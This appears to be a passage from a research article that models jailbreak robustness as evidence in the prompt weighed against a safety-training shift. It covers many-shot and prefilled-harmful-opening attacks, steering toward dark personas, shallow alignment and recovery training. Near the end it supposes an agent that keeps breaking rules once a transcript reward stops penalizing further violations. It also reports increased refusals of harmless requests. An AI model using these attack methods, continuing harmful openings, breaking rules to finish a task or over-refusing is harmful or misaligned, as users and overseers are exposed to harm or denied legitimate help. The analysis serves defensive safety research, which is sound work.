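D is the KL divergence between the distributions over models after and before training, and n is the number of training prompts. If 90% of the responses to a harmful request in the world's text are harmful and the model's error is 0.2, the model must respond harmfully at least 70% of the time. A model that has learned its training data well will therefore also reproduce the harmful parts of that data.

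Su and colleagues estimate that D is about the number of parameters and that n exceeds ten billion, so ϱ is below 1. For a model with a billion parameters and n at ten billion, ϱ is 0.22. But the bound for harmful prompts divides ϱ by h. They cite Meta's estimate that 0.2% of the documents in Llama 2's training data are harmful, which makes the bound 112, although total variation distance never exceeds 1. They consider 0.2% far too low, because a harmful document can consist mostly of lines that look harmless. But even with no training error, h would have to exceed 22% in this example for the bound to be informative. Observations have firmly established that pretrained models reproduce harmful text, but this theorem adds little support at realistic values.

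### Counting answers instead of weighing them

The second theorem concerns models after alignment training. For one harmful concept, Su and colleagues list the N answers a model might give, H of which are harmful. They assume that alignment does not remove the harmful answers, which is also true of the optimal policy at any finite reward. A model's probabilities for the N answers are the coordinates of a point. The point is in the harmful zone if the total probability of the harmful answers is at least a small threshold p. An attacker can move the point a distance of up to u by changing the query.

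If training yields a random model from some distribution, the probability that an attacker can jailbreak it is at least

1 − κ[1 − Φ(a + u√(N − 1))], with a ≈ [H − 1 − (N − 1)p]/√[(N − 1)p(1 − p)].

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The factor κ measures how concentrated the trained models are. It is their highest density in the region beyond the attacker's reach, relative to a uniform distribution over the whole space.

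The counts N and H enter because the proof measures volume. Take 1,000 possible answers, 100 of them harmful, and a threshold of 1%. At a uniformly random point, the harmful answers have a total probability of about 10%, so nearly every point is in the harmful zone, and the safe zone occupies about one part in 10⁶⁴ of the volume. Su and colleagues conclude that alignment is hard because the training data contain far more harmful answers than people could counter by writing safe ones.

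But training does not pick points uniformly. If it always produced a model in the region the attacker cannot reach, κ would be at least one divided by that region's share of the volume. The theorem's lower bound would then be zero or negative, and therefore uninformative. The theorem shows that a safe model must be highly concentrated, and successful training concentrates probability very strongly.

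The counts also depend on how we divide up the answers. Suppose we replace each harmful answer with ten rewordings that share its probability equally. A user sees as much harm as before, and L(x) is the same, but H rises from 100 to 1,000, N from 1,000 to 1,900, and a from 28 to 226. Only total probabilities matter in the closed form, so a single refusal with a probability of 99.99% outweighs any number of harmful texts that share the remainder. The number of harmful answers can still matter indirectly, since more varied answers give the reward model more chances to overrate one.

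The theorem also assumes, without deriving it, that the attacker can jailbreak every model within distance u of the harmful zone. Distance in this space doesn't reliably indicate how much evidence a prompt must supply. Raising the probability of harm to 1% changes it by about one percentage point whether it starts at one in 10,000 or one in a trillion. In log-odds, the first increase takes 4.6 nats and the second takes 23, or about one sentence and nearly five at d = 5. Su and colleagues propose a modified training objective because the KL penalty preserves the reference model's harmful answers.

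### When a longer prompt is not enough

The result of Wolf and colleagues holds only if bad behavior persists through a text. If a model writes a harmful sentence 1% of the time, regardless of what came before, no prompt can raise the rate above 1%. The probability that all n sentences of a text are harmful is then 0.01ⁿ, so no fixed α works for all lengths. As evidence for distinct components, Wolf and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of a LLaMA model with seven billion parameters, which separated good from bad statements with an average accuracy of 95% across 100 behaviors. This shows that the model represents the difference, but a model could do so without sticking to one kind of behavior for the rest of a text.

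Evidence may also accumulate more slowly than the prompt grows, for example because later sentences repeat what earlier ones already showed. Wolf and colleagues allow for this in an appendix, where the evidence from the n-th sentence shrinks in proportion to n^(−η), with η between 0 and 1. The total then grows roughly as d·n^(1−η). Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use the same power law to predict how chat models respond to growing context. If the prompt has to overcome E nats, the tipping point is at about

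n = (E/d)^(1/(1−η)),

which is the form that *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) gives for models learning a hidden structure from context.

When evidence accumulates more slowly, it takes more than T/d extra sentences to undo a reward shift of T nats. With E = 20 and d = 5, a shift of 10 nats moves the tipping point from 4 sentences to 6 if η is 0, but from 16 to 36 if η is 0.5. If η were above 1, the total evidence would be finite, and no prompt of any length could undo a large enough shift.

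A model's context window also limits how much evidence a prompt can supply. A window of 1,000 sentences holds up to 5,000 nats at d = 5 and η = 0. If E is 20 before training and safe responses score one point more than harmful ones, T would have to be 4,980 nats for E and T together to match that evidence, which requires a β of about 0.0002. At η = 0.5 the window holds only about 158 nats, and a β of 0.007 is enough. A strict limit on prompt length would therefore help most where evidence accumulates slowly, but it would also rule out long documents and conversations.

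None of these theorems covers filters outside the model. A policy always gives some response, so its probability of harm can approach one as L(x) grows, but a filter can withhold the response. If the filter misses one harmful response in 1,000, and the prompt doesn't affect that rate, harm reaches the user in at most one attempt in 1,000, however strongly the prompt favors the ill-behaved component. In their survey of defenses, Su and colleagues note that filters for unnatural-looking text fail against jailbreaks that people write by hand, and that some attacks target the filter as well as the model.

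## Experiments on context and training as competing evidence

If the reward shift T is the same after every prompt, training lowers the log-odds of harm by a constant and does not change the effect of context. We can test for this by giving a model increasing numbers of examples of some behavior, before and after training, and plotting the log-odds of the behavior against the number of examples. The whole curve moves down if training only changes the prior, but its slope changes if training alters how much each example counts. The closed form allows both, because T(x) can vary with the prompt, but the estimate that an attacker needs T/d extra sentences to offset the reward shift assumes that T is constant.

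Language models can learn a task or a style of answering from examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. It is useful for ordinary work, but it also means that a long prompt full of examples of bad behavior can make a model behave badly more often, even if it was trained not to.

### A formula for learning from examples

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, treat a model as a Bayesian learner that is unsure which of several tasks it faces. Task m has a prior probability ρ_m and gives each example in the prompt the probability p_m. If the examples are independent given the task, Bayes' rule makes the weight of task m after n examples proportional to ρ_m p_m^n. The next example's probability is the average of the p_m under these weights:

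P(next example | n examples) = Σ ρ_m p_m^(n+1) / Σ ρ_m p_m^n,

where both sums run over the tasks. The derivation treats all examples as identical. Real examples vary in length and informativeness, so Arora and colleagues replace n with Kn in the exponents, where K is an efficiency that they fit to the data.

With only two tasks, an unwanted one (+) and a wanted one (−), the log-odds of the unwanted task are

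ln(ρ₊/ρ₋) + nK ln(p₊/p₋).

This is the two-component mixture of Wolf and colleagues, with K ln(p₊/p₋) in place of d and examples in place of sentences. Suppose ρ₊ is one in a million, K is 1, p₊ is 0.9 and p₋ is 0.1. Each example adds 2.2 nats, so the tasks become equally likely after 6.3 examples. Lowering the prior log-odds by 10 nats raises this number to 10.8, and halving K raises it to 12.6. Both changed models would behave well after a few examples, so a test that short could not distinguish the two changes. With many examples, the probability of the next one levels off at p₊, so training could also work by lowering p₊.

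### Small models trained on known sources

Arora and colleagues first tested the formula in a setting where they knew the right answer. They trained small GPT-2-style models, with up to 16 layers, on text from five artificial random sources in equal shares. The fitted priors were roughly equal, matching those shares. When fitted to only the first 5% of each curve, the formula predicted the rest with an average error of 4.9% of the mean probability, against 6.2% for a power law and 8.1% for a logistic curve. When fitted to the first 10%, the power law did slightly better than the formula.

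They then fine-tuned these models on text from one of the five sources. A small amount of supervised fine-tuning moved the prior strongly towards that source but left the model's knowledge of the other sources, measured by the fitted p_m, largely unchanged. Further fine-tuning reduced that knowledge as well. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before their priors moved.

DPO lowered p_m for every source, including the favored one. Under the closed form, a reward that depends only on a text's source, with a finite gap between sources, would change only the priors. The result doesn't contradict this, because the preferred text in every comparison came from the same source. The loss therefore had no finite optimum, and the result depended on when training stopped.

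The formula also fitted worse after heavier supervised fine-tuning. Its error was about 3% after the lightest fine-tuning and 11% after the heaviest, and the fit of the rival curves worsened just as much. The claim that training only moves a prior is therefore best supported where there was little training.

### Llama 3.1 before and after instruction tuning

Arora and colleagues tested seven real instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on two reasoning tasks, three sets of personality questions and the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The Bayesian formula had an average error of 16.3%, and the three rival curves had errors between 16.0% and 16.8%. Arora and colleagues therefore don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners. No curve fitted well on HarmBench, where the Bayesian formula's error ranged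 from 19% to 121% of the mean probability, depending on the model.

Arora and colleagues also compared the Base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning lowered the fitted prior probability of complying with harmful requests and of adopting three unpleasant personas. But with enough examples, the fitted probability of the unwanted task approached one in both versions. They conclude that instruction tuning changed the prior over tasks but not the model's knowledge of them.

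Results in Arora and colleagues' appendix suggest that training changed more than the prior. For harmful requests, the fitted efficiency K rose from 0.015 in Base to 0.035 in Instruct, while p₊ fell from 0.85 to 0.39. For the personas, K fell by more than half and p₊ rose from around 0.6 to nearly 1. K alone does not give the evidence per example, which also depends on p₋, but a pure change of prior would have left all of these values unchanged. Part of the fall in p₊ may come from the measurement, because Arora and colleagues recorded the probability of one fixed opening phrase, and a tuned model might comply in other words.

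The comparison also covers all of Llama's post-training, including supervised fine-tuning. T compares a policy with the reference used in its own reward training, so the difference between the two versions is not an estimate of T.

### Adding a constant inside the model

A more controlled experiment adds the shift by hand. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it processes a prompt. Bigelow and colleagues built such vectors from the average difference in activations between two contrasting sets of prompts, and varied the strength m at which they added them. Their model of the combined effect is

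log-odds of the behavior = b + a·m + γN^(1−η).

N is the number of examples, b is the starting log-odds, a converts steering strength into nats, and γ sets the weight of the examples. As in the previous section, η makes evidence grow more slowly than the prompt does.

They tested this on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona came with 1,000 questions asking whether a statement is something the model would say. Prompts included up to 128 questions answered as the persona would answer them. For each persona, the researchers fitted the four parameters to 725 averages, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 numbers of examples. The predicted and observed probabilities for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a correlation of 0.98 on steering strengths left out of the fit.

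The formula also accounts for sudden changes in behavior. With b = −6, γ = 2, η = 0.5 and no steering, the probability of the behavior is 0.2% without examples, 12% after 4, 50% after 9 and 88% after 16. The log-odds rise smoothly throughout, but most of the change in probability happens between 4 and 16 examples. Steering that lowers the log-odds by 4 nats moves the tipping point, where the probability reaches 50%, from 9 examples to 25. Bigelow and colleagues predicted such tipping points from the fitted parameters, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed values.

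The result was similar in other models, with a correlation across all conditions of 0.98 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.98 for Llama 3.1 70B. Llama 3.1 70B adopted the personas after only a few examples, so greater size did not make the prior harder to overcome. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) found a similar pattern in a task unrelated to safety, in which models had to report what an image showed when it contradicted their training. Examples helped models with 32 and 235 billion parameters more than models with 4 and 8 billion.

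These correlations are a weaker test than they seem. Most of the omitted steering strengths lay between strengths used in the fit, and many of the averages are near zero or one, where any S-shaped curve fits well. A high correlation also doesn't rule out some effect of steering on the slope. Additivity fails at large steering strengths, where the models' answers drifted towards 50% even after many examples.

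The clean curves also depend on examples that all support the same conclusion. In *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), a language model rated the emotions in a story after every sentence. The evidence per sentence varied so much with the text that the researchers did not try to model its accumulation directly. We may therefore learn little about an ordinary conversation from a γ fitted to repeated questions.

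Steering resembles a reward shift only in its effect on the log-odds. The experimenter adds the same vector for every prompt, whereas T(x) depends on the rewards of the responses to x. The reward's range and β limit the size of a reward shift, but nothing similar limits steering strength. Adding a vector to an already trained model also doesn't maximize any objective. The experiments show that a constant can be added to a model's log-odds without much change in how examples affect them, but not that reward training adds such a constant.

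### Reward training with a known optimum

In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the closed-form expression for the optimal policy. Under this expression, when two responses earn the same reward, the optimal policy must keep the reference's log-odds between them. So if the reference prefers one response because of something earlier in the prompt, the trained policy must keep that preference in full, even though the reward does not depend on it.

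The experiments used four-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences for which the correct Bayesian beliefs could be computed. Further training then rewarded the models for choosing any token from the right class. The reference model's preferences among tokens within a class depended on a part of the context that did not affect the reward. A slope of 1 between the trained policy's log-odds and the reference model's means that training fully preserved these preferences. At β = 0.04 and above, reinforcement learning with the KL penalty, GRPO and DPO all gave slopes between 0.93 and 1.02.

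Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, reduced the policy's response to this part of the context to 15% of its original strength. The training answers came from a demonstrator whose choice within a class ignored that part. A simple linear readout could still recover the information from the activations almost as well as before. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty also lost the preference, usually by settling on one token per class. For GRPO, the change from losing the preference to keeping it came at a β somewhere between 0.003 and 0.02. Open language models showed the same contrast in a coarser test. Their preferences among equally rewarded responses moved away from the base model's without the penalty and returned to them with it.

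This is the best evidence that trained networks can reach the closed-form optimum, at least in small models and on the kind of prompt they were trained on. The result is mixed for safety, because the penalty that preserves variety among good answers also preserves any effect of context that the reward doesn't counter, which can include the effect of a harmful context. The supervised model became less responsive to context because nothing in its objective preserved the reference model's preferences.

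### When training multiplies the log-odds

*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of training data from the effect of the training objective. Small transformers predicted labels that followed either a simple rule or a richer one. Further training without the richer rule lowered that rule's implied prior from 25% to about one in 25 million. The models' response to evidence stayed within 0.03 of what Bayes' rule requires for the new prior, so in this case training changed only the prior.

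When the researchers replaced the usual logarithmic score with a reward equal to the probability assigned to the observed label, the prior did not change, but all log-odds grew by a factor of eight to ten. This objective rewards extreme predictions and has no KL penalty, so the closed form does not apply to it.

The difference matters for harmful contexts because multiplying a log-odds of zero leaves it at zero. The table applies three possible effects of training to the earlier example, where the log-odds after N examples are −6 + 2√N.

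| Effect of training | Behavior after 4 examples | Behavior after 16 examples | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 88% | 9 examples |
| Subtracts 16 nats | 0.0000015% | 0.00008% | 121 examples |
| Multiplies log-odds by 9 | 0.0000015% | more than 99.9999% | 9 examples |
| Halves the evidence per example | 1.8% | 12% | 36 examples |

After four examples, the second and third models are equally safe, but one becomes unsafe after five more examples and the other after 117 more.

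Li and colleagues also tested 14 published checkpoints of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families, including a line trained for reasoning. After three pieces of evidence for the richer rule, the models' predictions moved only 9% to 43% as far as Bayes' rule predicts. A Bayesian learner with a prior as low as 0.5% would have moved by more than 80%. No choice of prior reproduced any model's curve. The shape of the response was the same at every stage of post-training, so the departure from Bayes' rule was already present in the base models. A weak response to context therefore does not prove that safety training has installed a strong prior.

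### When training changes how evidence counts

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Signal detection theory distinguishes a judge's general tendency to give one answer from its sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of text apart. A change of prior affects only the tendency. Post-training lowered sensitivity by an average of 0.34 standard deviations, although the models' activations still contained the information needed to separate the texts. Post-training also corrected the answers of several models that had done badly on a second task, judging whether negated statements were true.

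Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts came from an AI. An ideal judge would shift its log-odds by exactly the change in prior log-odds. The base models shifted theirs by less, and most of the post-trained models shifted theirs by more. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a preliminary test of four OLMo-3-7B checkpoints. A stronger prior for a rule made the model less likely to abandon it after one failure, as Bayes' theorem predicts, but post-training made the model more likely to switch. Although neither study concerns harmful behavior, both suggest that post-training can make a model more sensitive to information in the prompt, which would raise d and offset some of the benefit of a reward shift.

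The prior may also fade as the context grows. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed base and instruction-tuned models sequences of coin flips, for which the correct posterior is known. All the models started with a bias towards heads, and most of their errors came from this prior rather than from how they updated it. But in the formula that best fit their updates, the weight of both the prior and earlier flips shrinks by a constant factor at each step. If this factor were 0.95, the prior would keep only 8% of its weight after 50 flips, and all the flips together could never count for more than 20 new ones. A safety prior that faded like this would protect short conversations better than long ones. It is unknown whether priors over personas fade in this way.

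Safety training can also reduce the effect of examples. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 conversations, some of which contained many examples of an assistant misbehaving, followed by an appropriate reply. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning made bad responses less likely initially but did not change how quickly further examples raised their probability. In this study, fine-tuning reduced both. On three of the four test sets, additional examples no longer made the bad response more likely. The model kept its ability to learn from harmless examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before.

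This is the clearest case in which safety training changed more than the prior. It is compatible with the closed form, since a reward that favors good replies after bad examples could make T(x) grow with the number of those examples. Ackerman and Panickssery used supervised fine-tuning without a reward or a KL penalty, and fewer than 50 harmful examples fit in the model's context window, so we can't tell from their result how a reward-trained model would behave after several hundred.

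### What would count against additivity

At the exact optimum, the log-odds of harm always equal L(x) − T(x), so a change in the slope of the curves refutes only the assumption that T is constant. To test the closed form on a real model, we would have to compute T(x) independently of the trained policy, using the reference, the reward model and the β from a single training run. For each number of examples in the prompt, we would estimate T(x) from the reference's responses and compare it with the measured drop in log-odds.

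If the drop matched T(x) at every length, the policy would be at its optimum even if the curve's slope had changed. If T(x) stayed at 10 nats while the measured drop shrank from 10 nats to 2 as examples accumulated, training would have missed the optimum in long contexts. The published comparisons of harmful behavior can't be used to distinguish these cases, because they use finished models, steering or supervised fine-tuning, and none reports T(x).

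Such a test would require many samples for free-text responses, because one class of response becomes very rare at each end of the curve. Yes-or-no questions avoid this problem because the experimenter can read both answers' probabilities directly from the model and needs only two rewards per question to compute the tilt.

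## How the tilt acts while a response is being written

Each token of a response becomes context for the next. The reference model has learned from its training data that text opening with "Sure, here is how" usually goes on to explain how. The first few words of a response can therefore create a harmful context even if the prompt alone did not.

### The next-token form of the optimum

Let u be an unfinished response to prompt x. The optimal policy's probability of writing u is the sum of π*(y|x) over all complete responses y that begin with u, which is

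π*(u|x) = π_ref(u|x) exp(V(x,u)/β) / Z(x),

where

V(x,u) = β log E_ref[exp(r(x,y)/β) | y begins with u].

To estimate V(x,u), the value of the unfinished response, we would let the reference finish it many times, average exp(r/β) over the results, take the logarithm and multiply by β. The value of a complete response is its reward, and the value before the first token is β log Z(x). If we add one more token, a, and divide the formula for ua by the formula for u, we get

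π*(a|x,u) = π_ref(a|x,u) exp([V(x,ua) − V(x,u)]/β).

The optimal policy makes a token more likely than the reference does if the token raises the value, and less likely if it lowers the value. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses this form to steer a model while it writes. *From r to Q∗* (2024) gives an earlier token-level account, in which a model trained with DPO encodes such values in its output scores. Many training programs apply the KL penalty token by token. This doesn't change the optimum if later tokens count as much as earlier ones, because, as *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes, the token penalties then add up to the penalty on the whole response.

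When we sum log[π*(a|x,u)/π_ref(a|x,u)] over the tokens of a response, the intermediate values cancel and leave r(x,y)/β − log Z(x). *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) restates this standard result. The reward fixes the total change in a response's log-probability, and the values determine how that change is divided among the tokens.

The formula also applies when someone else has written the start of the response. That opening becomes part of the context, and the log-odds of a harmful completion are still L minus T, with both terms computed from the reference model's continuations of the opening.

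### Where the value is flat

If every continuation of u would earn the same reward, no token can change the value, so the exponent is zero and the optimal policy equals the reference until the response ends. This is harmless after a refusal, because the reference will usually finish the refusal. It is a problem when u is a harmful opening and the response will be scored as harmful whatever comes next, because the optimal policy then continues it just as the reference would.

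Young (2026) builds a theory on this point in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, which calls the number of tokens that settle a response's harm score the harm horizon. The training signal at each position is the covariance, over possible next tokens, between the expected harm after a token and the parameter change that would make that token more likely. Beyond the horizon, the next token doesn't change the expected harm, so the covariance is zero. Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well developers optimize them.

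That conclusion holds only to the extent that the opening determines the reward. A reward model that scores the whole response may rate an answer that starts to comply and then stops higher than one that complies to the end.

For example, suppose the reference model refuses a harmful request outright 10% of the time and starts to comply the other 90%. Once it has started, it finishes the harmful answer 98% of the time and turns back the other 2%. The reward is 1 for an outright refusal and 0 for a finished harmful answer, and β is 0.1.

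| | Starts to comply | Turns back after starting | Finishes the harmful answer, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90% | 2% | 88% |
| Optimum, turning back earns 0 | 0.04% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Optimum, turning back earns 0.5 | 0.16% | 75% | 0.04% |
| Optimum, turning back earns 1 | 15% | 99.8% | 0.03% |

If the reward gives no credit for turning back after starting to comply, it affects only the opening of the response. Half a point of credit raises the chance of turning back from 2% to 75%. The reference model's log-odds against turning back are 3.9 nats, so any credit above 0.39 points makes turning back more likely than not. With full credit, starting to comply loses little reward, so the optimal policy starts to comply 15% of the time. Partial credit is therefore better if half an answer already does some damage.

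The last column is nearly the same for all three optimal policies. A test in which each policy writes its own openings would not show whether a policy recovers from a bad start almost always or almost never.

### What the measurements show

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named the pattern "shallow safety alignment" and made the best-known early measurement of it. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer from another model. They computed the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token distributions at every token of these answers. The divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later.

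The chat models' refusals were also very uniform. Llama's chat model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. When the researchers made the base models begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. These five words lowered the log-odds of a harmful response by 4.6 nats for Llama and 6.4 for Gemma. Since the base models already finish most refusals safely, safety training has little left to change after a refusal has begun.

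Harmful openings had the opposite effect. Llama's chat model refused nearly all direct requests, but it produced harmful text 42% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57% of the time when given the first 40.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, found the same shape in Llama 3.1 8B. The divergence started at about 1.8 nats and fell to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. They then lowered the chat model's scores, at each step, for tokens that the base model favored more than the chat model did, in proportion to the gap. After a harmful opening of four tokens, this cut harmful completions from 47.5% to 0.2%. The change would have had no effect if the two models had agreed completely after the opening, so safety training must have left some useful signal there.

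Results are mixed for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports that the divergence of two safety-tuned models, STAR-1 and SafeChain, is low throughout or declines as the reasoning gets longer, and that its own method keeps the divergence higher. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that rewards a program can check produced a high divergence throughout the response on safety prompts and a very low one on general prompts.

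A token's position may matter less than its role in the response. *EOPSA* (2026) trains a model to imitate a safer teacher and sorts the tokens on which the two differ. Those that carry intent, risk or a change of direction make up 29.0% of the tokens but account for 48.3% of the divergence, about 2.3 times as much per token as the rest.

Divergence is an imperfect measure of depth. As with whole prompts, it can be low because safe continuations are too rare for the reward to make them likely. If the reference model continues safely after some harmful opening once in 100 million attempts, a reward shift of 10 nats raises this only to 0.02%, and the divergence over the rest of the response is 0.002 nats.

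A high divergence can also be misleading. Young points out that training on the opening can change later text in ways unrelated to safety, because all positions share the network's parameters. Young therefore recommends measuring the probability of recovery at several depths alongside the divergence.

### Weak gradients in training

The second explanation for shallow alignment concerns training, and it would apply even if the optimal policy did recover from harmful openings. A model grows more confident about the next token once a response is under way. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's score is one minus the probability the model already gives it. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 1%, the push is 0.99, while a later token with a probability of 99% gets a push of only 0.01. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Autoregressive Consistency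 Hurts Safety Alignment* that gradients shrink where the model is already confident, in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so training mostly changes the early tokens.

They measured this confidence in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both, the probability of the next token rose sharply over the first positions, then levelled off around 0.5. This supports the general idea but not the theorem, which assumes near-certainty. At a probability of 0.5, its bound on the gradient is larger than any value the gradient could take, and the push in supervised fine-tuning is still half its maximum. The theorem also requires smaller learning steps the longer training lasts, so it doesn't describe a run that continues until the policy reaches the optimum.

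Qi and colleagues describe a different gap in training, which probably matters more after harmful openings. People who write example responses don't refuse halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, the model learns only from its own responses. Once it opens with a refusal nearly every time, it almost never encounters a harmful opening to recover from.

Fixing this would barely improve the score on the penalized objective. In the table, the policy for which turning back earns 0.5 starts to comply about once in 620 responses. If it then turned back only 2% of the time, like the reference, instead of 75%, its score would drop by 0.0002 points. A training run could therefore come very close to the best possible score and still produce a policy that responds wrongly after a harmful opening.

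Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, show that changing the training procedure can extend the effect of safety training beyond the first few tokens. They kept the DPO loss but ordered the preference pairs from easy to hard in three stages. Each stage also used the previous stage's policy as its new reference. If the underlying reward is the same throughout, the closed form adds one reward shift per stage, as though β were a third as large. The optimum therefore changed along with the procedure, and the result can't show which change extended the effect.

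### An experiment to separate the explanations

The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Developers have to change the reward if the value is flat after a harmful opening, but if it isn't flat and training has missed the optimum, they need better training data or more exploration.

We can find out which is the case with rejection sampling, which draws from the optimal policy without any training. The experimenter would take the reference model, the reward model and β from one training run and use them to rejection-sample continuations of a set of harmful openings. The fraction of accepted continuations that turn back from the harmful opening is the optimal policy's recovery rate, which can then be compared with the rates of the reference and the trained policy.

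When a trained policy rarely recovers, the reward is responsible if the optimum recovers no more often than the reference, and training is responsible if the optimum recovers far more often than the policy does, such as 75% of the time against 3%. Sampling the optimum by rejection takes about 38 draws from the reference for each accepted continuation in the example with half a point of credit, and more where recovery is rarer.

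Estimating V and picking tokens one at a time would take less computation, but small errors in V can accumulate. In one example by Rohatgi and colleagues, a fixed relative error in the estimates leads to an error in the final distribution that grows with the square root of the response's length.

In another test, developers would start some training responses from partly written harmful answers and keep everything else, including the reward function, the same. If all continuations earn equal reward, the extra data provide no signal and recovery should not improve, so an improvement would mean that the value was not flat.

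### Training a model to recover

Young proposes adding a recovery penalty, a charge for each position in a harmful text at which the model fails to begin a refusal. Beyond the harm horizon, the optimal probability of a token that begins a refusal is then

σ(logit(p₀) + μγ^(t−1)),

where p₀ is the base model's probability of such a token, logit(p₀) is its log-odds, μ is the size of the penalty, and γ, at most 1, determines how fast the penalty fades with position t. The penalty adds a constant to the log-odds, as the reward shift does. If p₀ is 0.1% and μ is 5, the probability rises to 13%. With γ = 1 and the same p₀ at each step, a model would have a 75% chance of starting to recover within ten tokens. With γ = 0.9, the shift has shrunk to 0.7 nats by the 20th token, and the probability there is only 0.2%.

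This formula gives the penalty and the divergence equal weight at every harmful text. In the full objective, the divergence is weighted by how often the policy writes that text, which may be almost never, so the actual shift could be much larger. Young also warns that refusing mid-answer is sometimes worse than finishing with proper context.

Qi and colleagues tested a simpler method, supervised fine-tuning on refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer. They used 256 such examples, half of them with up to 100 tokens of harmful text before the refusal, and mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's usefulness. After this training, Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when its response began with five harmful tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when it began with 40. Its win rate on a general benchmark fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

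The improvement in log-odds was between 3.2 and 3.6 nats at each of the four depths tested, so it did not fade with depth over this range. These are averages over many requests, and single requests may have behaved differently. The result also can't separate the two explanations, because the method supplies both the missing data and a new target.

Training a model to recover from harmful text at one point in a response only partly helps it recover at other points. Lyu and colleagues compared three ways of fine-tuning the same Llama model and tested each with 50 tokens of harmful text, placed either at the start of a response or inside a refusal.

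| Fine-tuning | Harmful, text at the start | Harmful, text inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Recovery from harmful text inside a refusal | 11.0% | 3.4% |

The first row shows that beginning a response with a refusal gives little protection once harmful text follows. The latest text can outweigh what came before, as in the earlier sections on evidence from the prompt.

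### Putting the decision before the answer

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, accept that a short stretch of text determines the rest of the response and try to improve that stretch. Their models first write an assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, then the reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model if the decision matches the known nature of the conversation and a reply follows. In another, an outside model judges the reply.

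On five benchmarks of multi-turn conversations, training raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average rate of safe responses from 59.9% to 90.4% with the first reward and to 92.9% with the second. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 46.1% to 93.4% with the first reward and to 87.6% with the second. With the format and the first version's instructions but no training, the rates reached only 66.3% for Llama and 71.8% for Qwen. Training with the first reward also increased refusals of harmless requests on one test, from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

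Ma and colleagues report that the divergence caused by training now spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because they scored every model on an ordinary answer from the original model. That answer contains no assessment or decision, and they took the position of the decision from other responses.

The paper's experiments on the decision itself are more informative. Even the untrained models replied safely every time when "refuse" was written into the response. When "comply" was written in on harmful requests, the untrained models' safety dropped sharply, while the trained models remained far safer.

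With the first reward, by contrast, every non-empty reply gets the same reward once the decision is written. The value is therefore flat, and the closed form predicts that the trained model should reply like the untrained one. But the Llama model trained with this reward was about as safe after a forced "comply" as when it made its own decision, so training had changed the replies in a way the reward did not require. This is plausible because the updates also covered the reply's tokens, and the KL coefficient was 0.001, so a nat of unnecessary divergence lowered the objective by only 0.001. This departure from the optimum made the model safer, but a developer can't count on that in general.

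The protection weakens when harmful text follows a forced "refuse". The untrained models lose most of their safety within a few tokens. The trained Llama model loses it gradually, while the trained Qwen model does little better than its untrained version when the harmful text is longer.

### Long conversations and agents

The same reasoning applies to conversations and to transcripts of agents that take many actions. The main difference is that the policy can't tilt a user's message or a tool's output, so the value before the message or output is the ordinary average of the values after it.

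A reward for a whole transcript can stop penalizing violations after the first one. Suppose an agent loses one point the first time it breaks a rule, loses nothing for further violations, and gains one point for finishing its task. After the first violation, the reward depends only on whether the agent finishes. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds of finishing by about 22,000, even if finishing means breaking more rules. The reward still favors correcting course if the agent loses a point for every violation, or if stopping and reporting the mistake scores higher than finishing. But the agent will reliably correct course only if this advantage, divided by β, exceeds the reference model's log-odds of carrying on by several nats.

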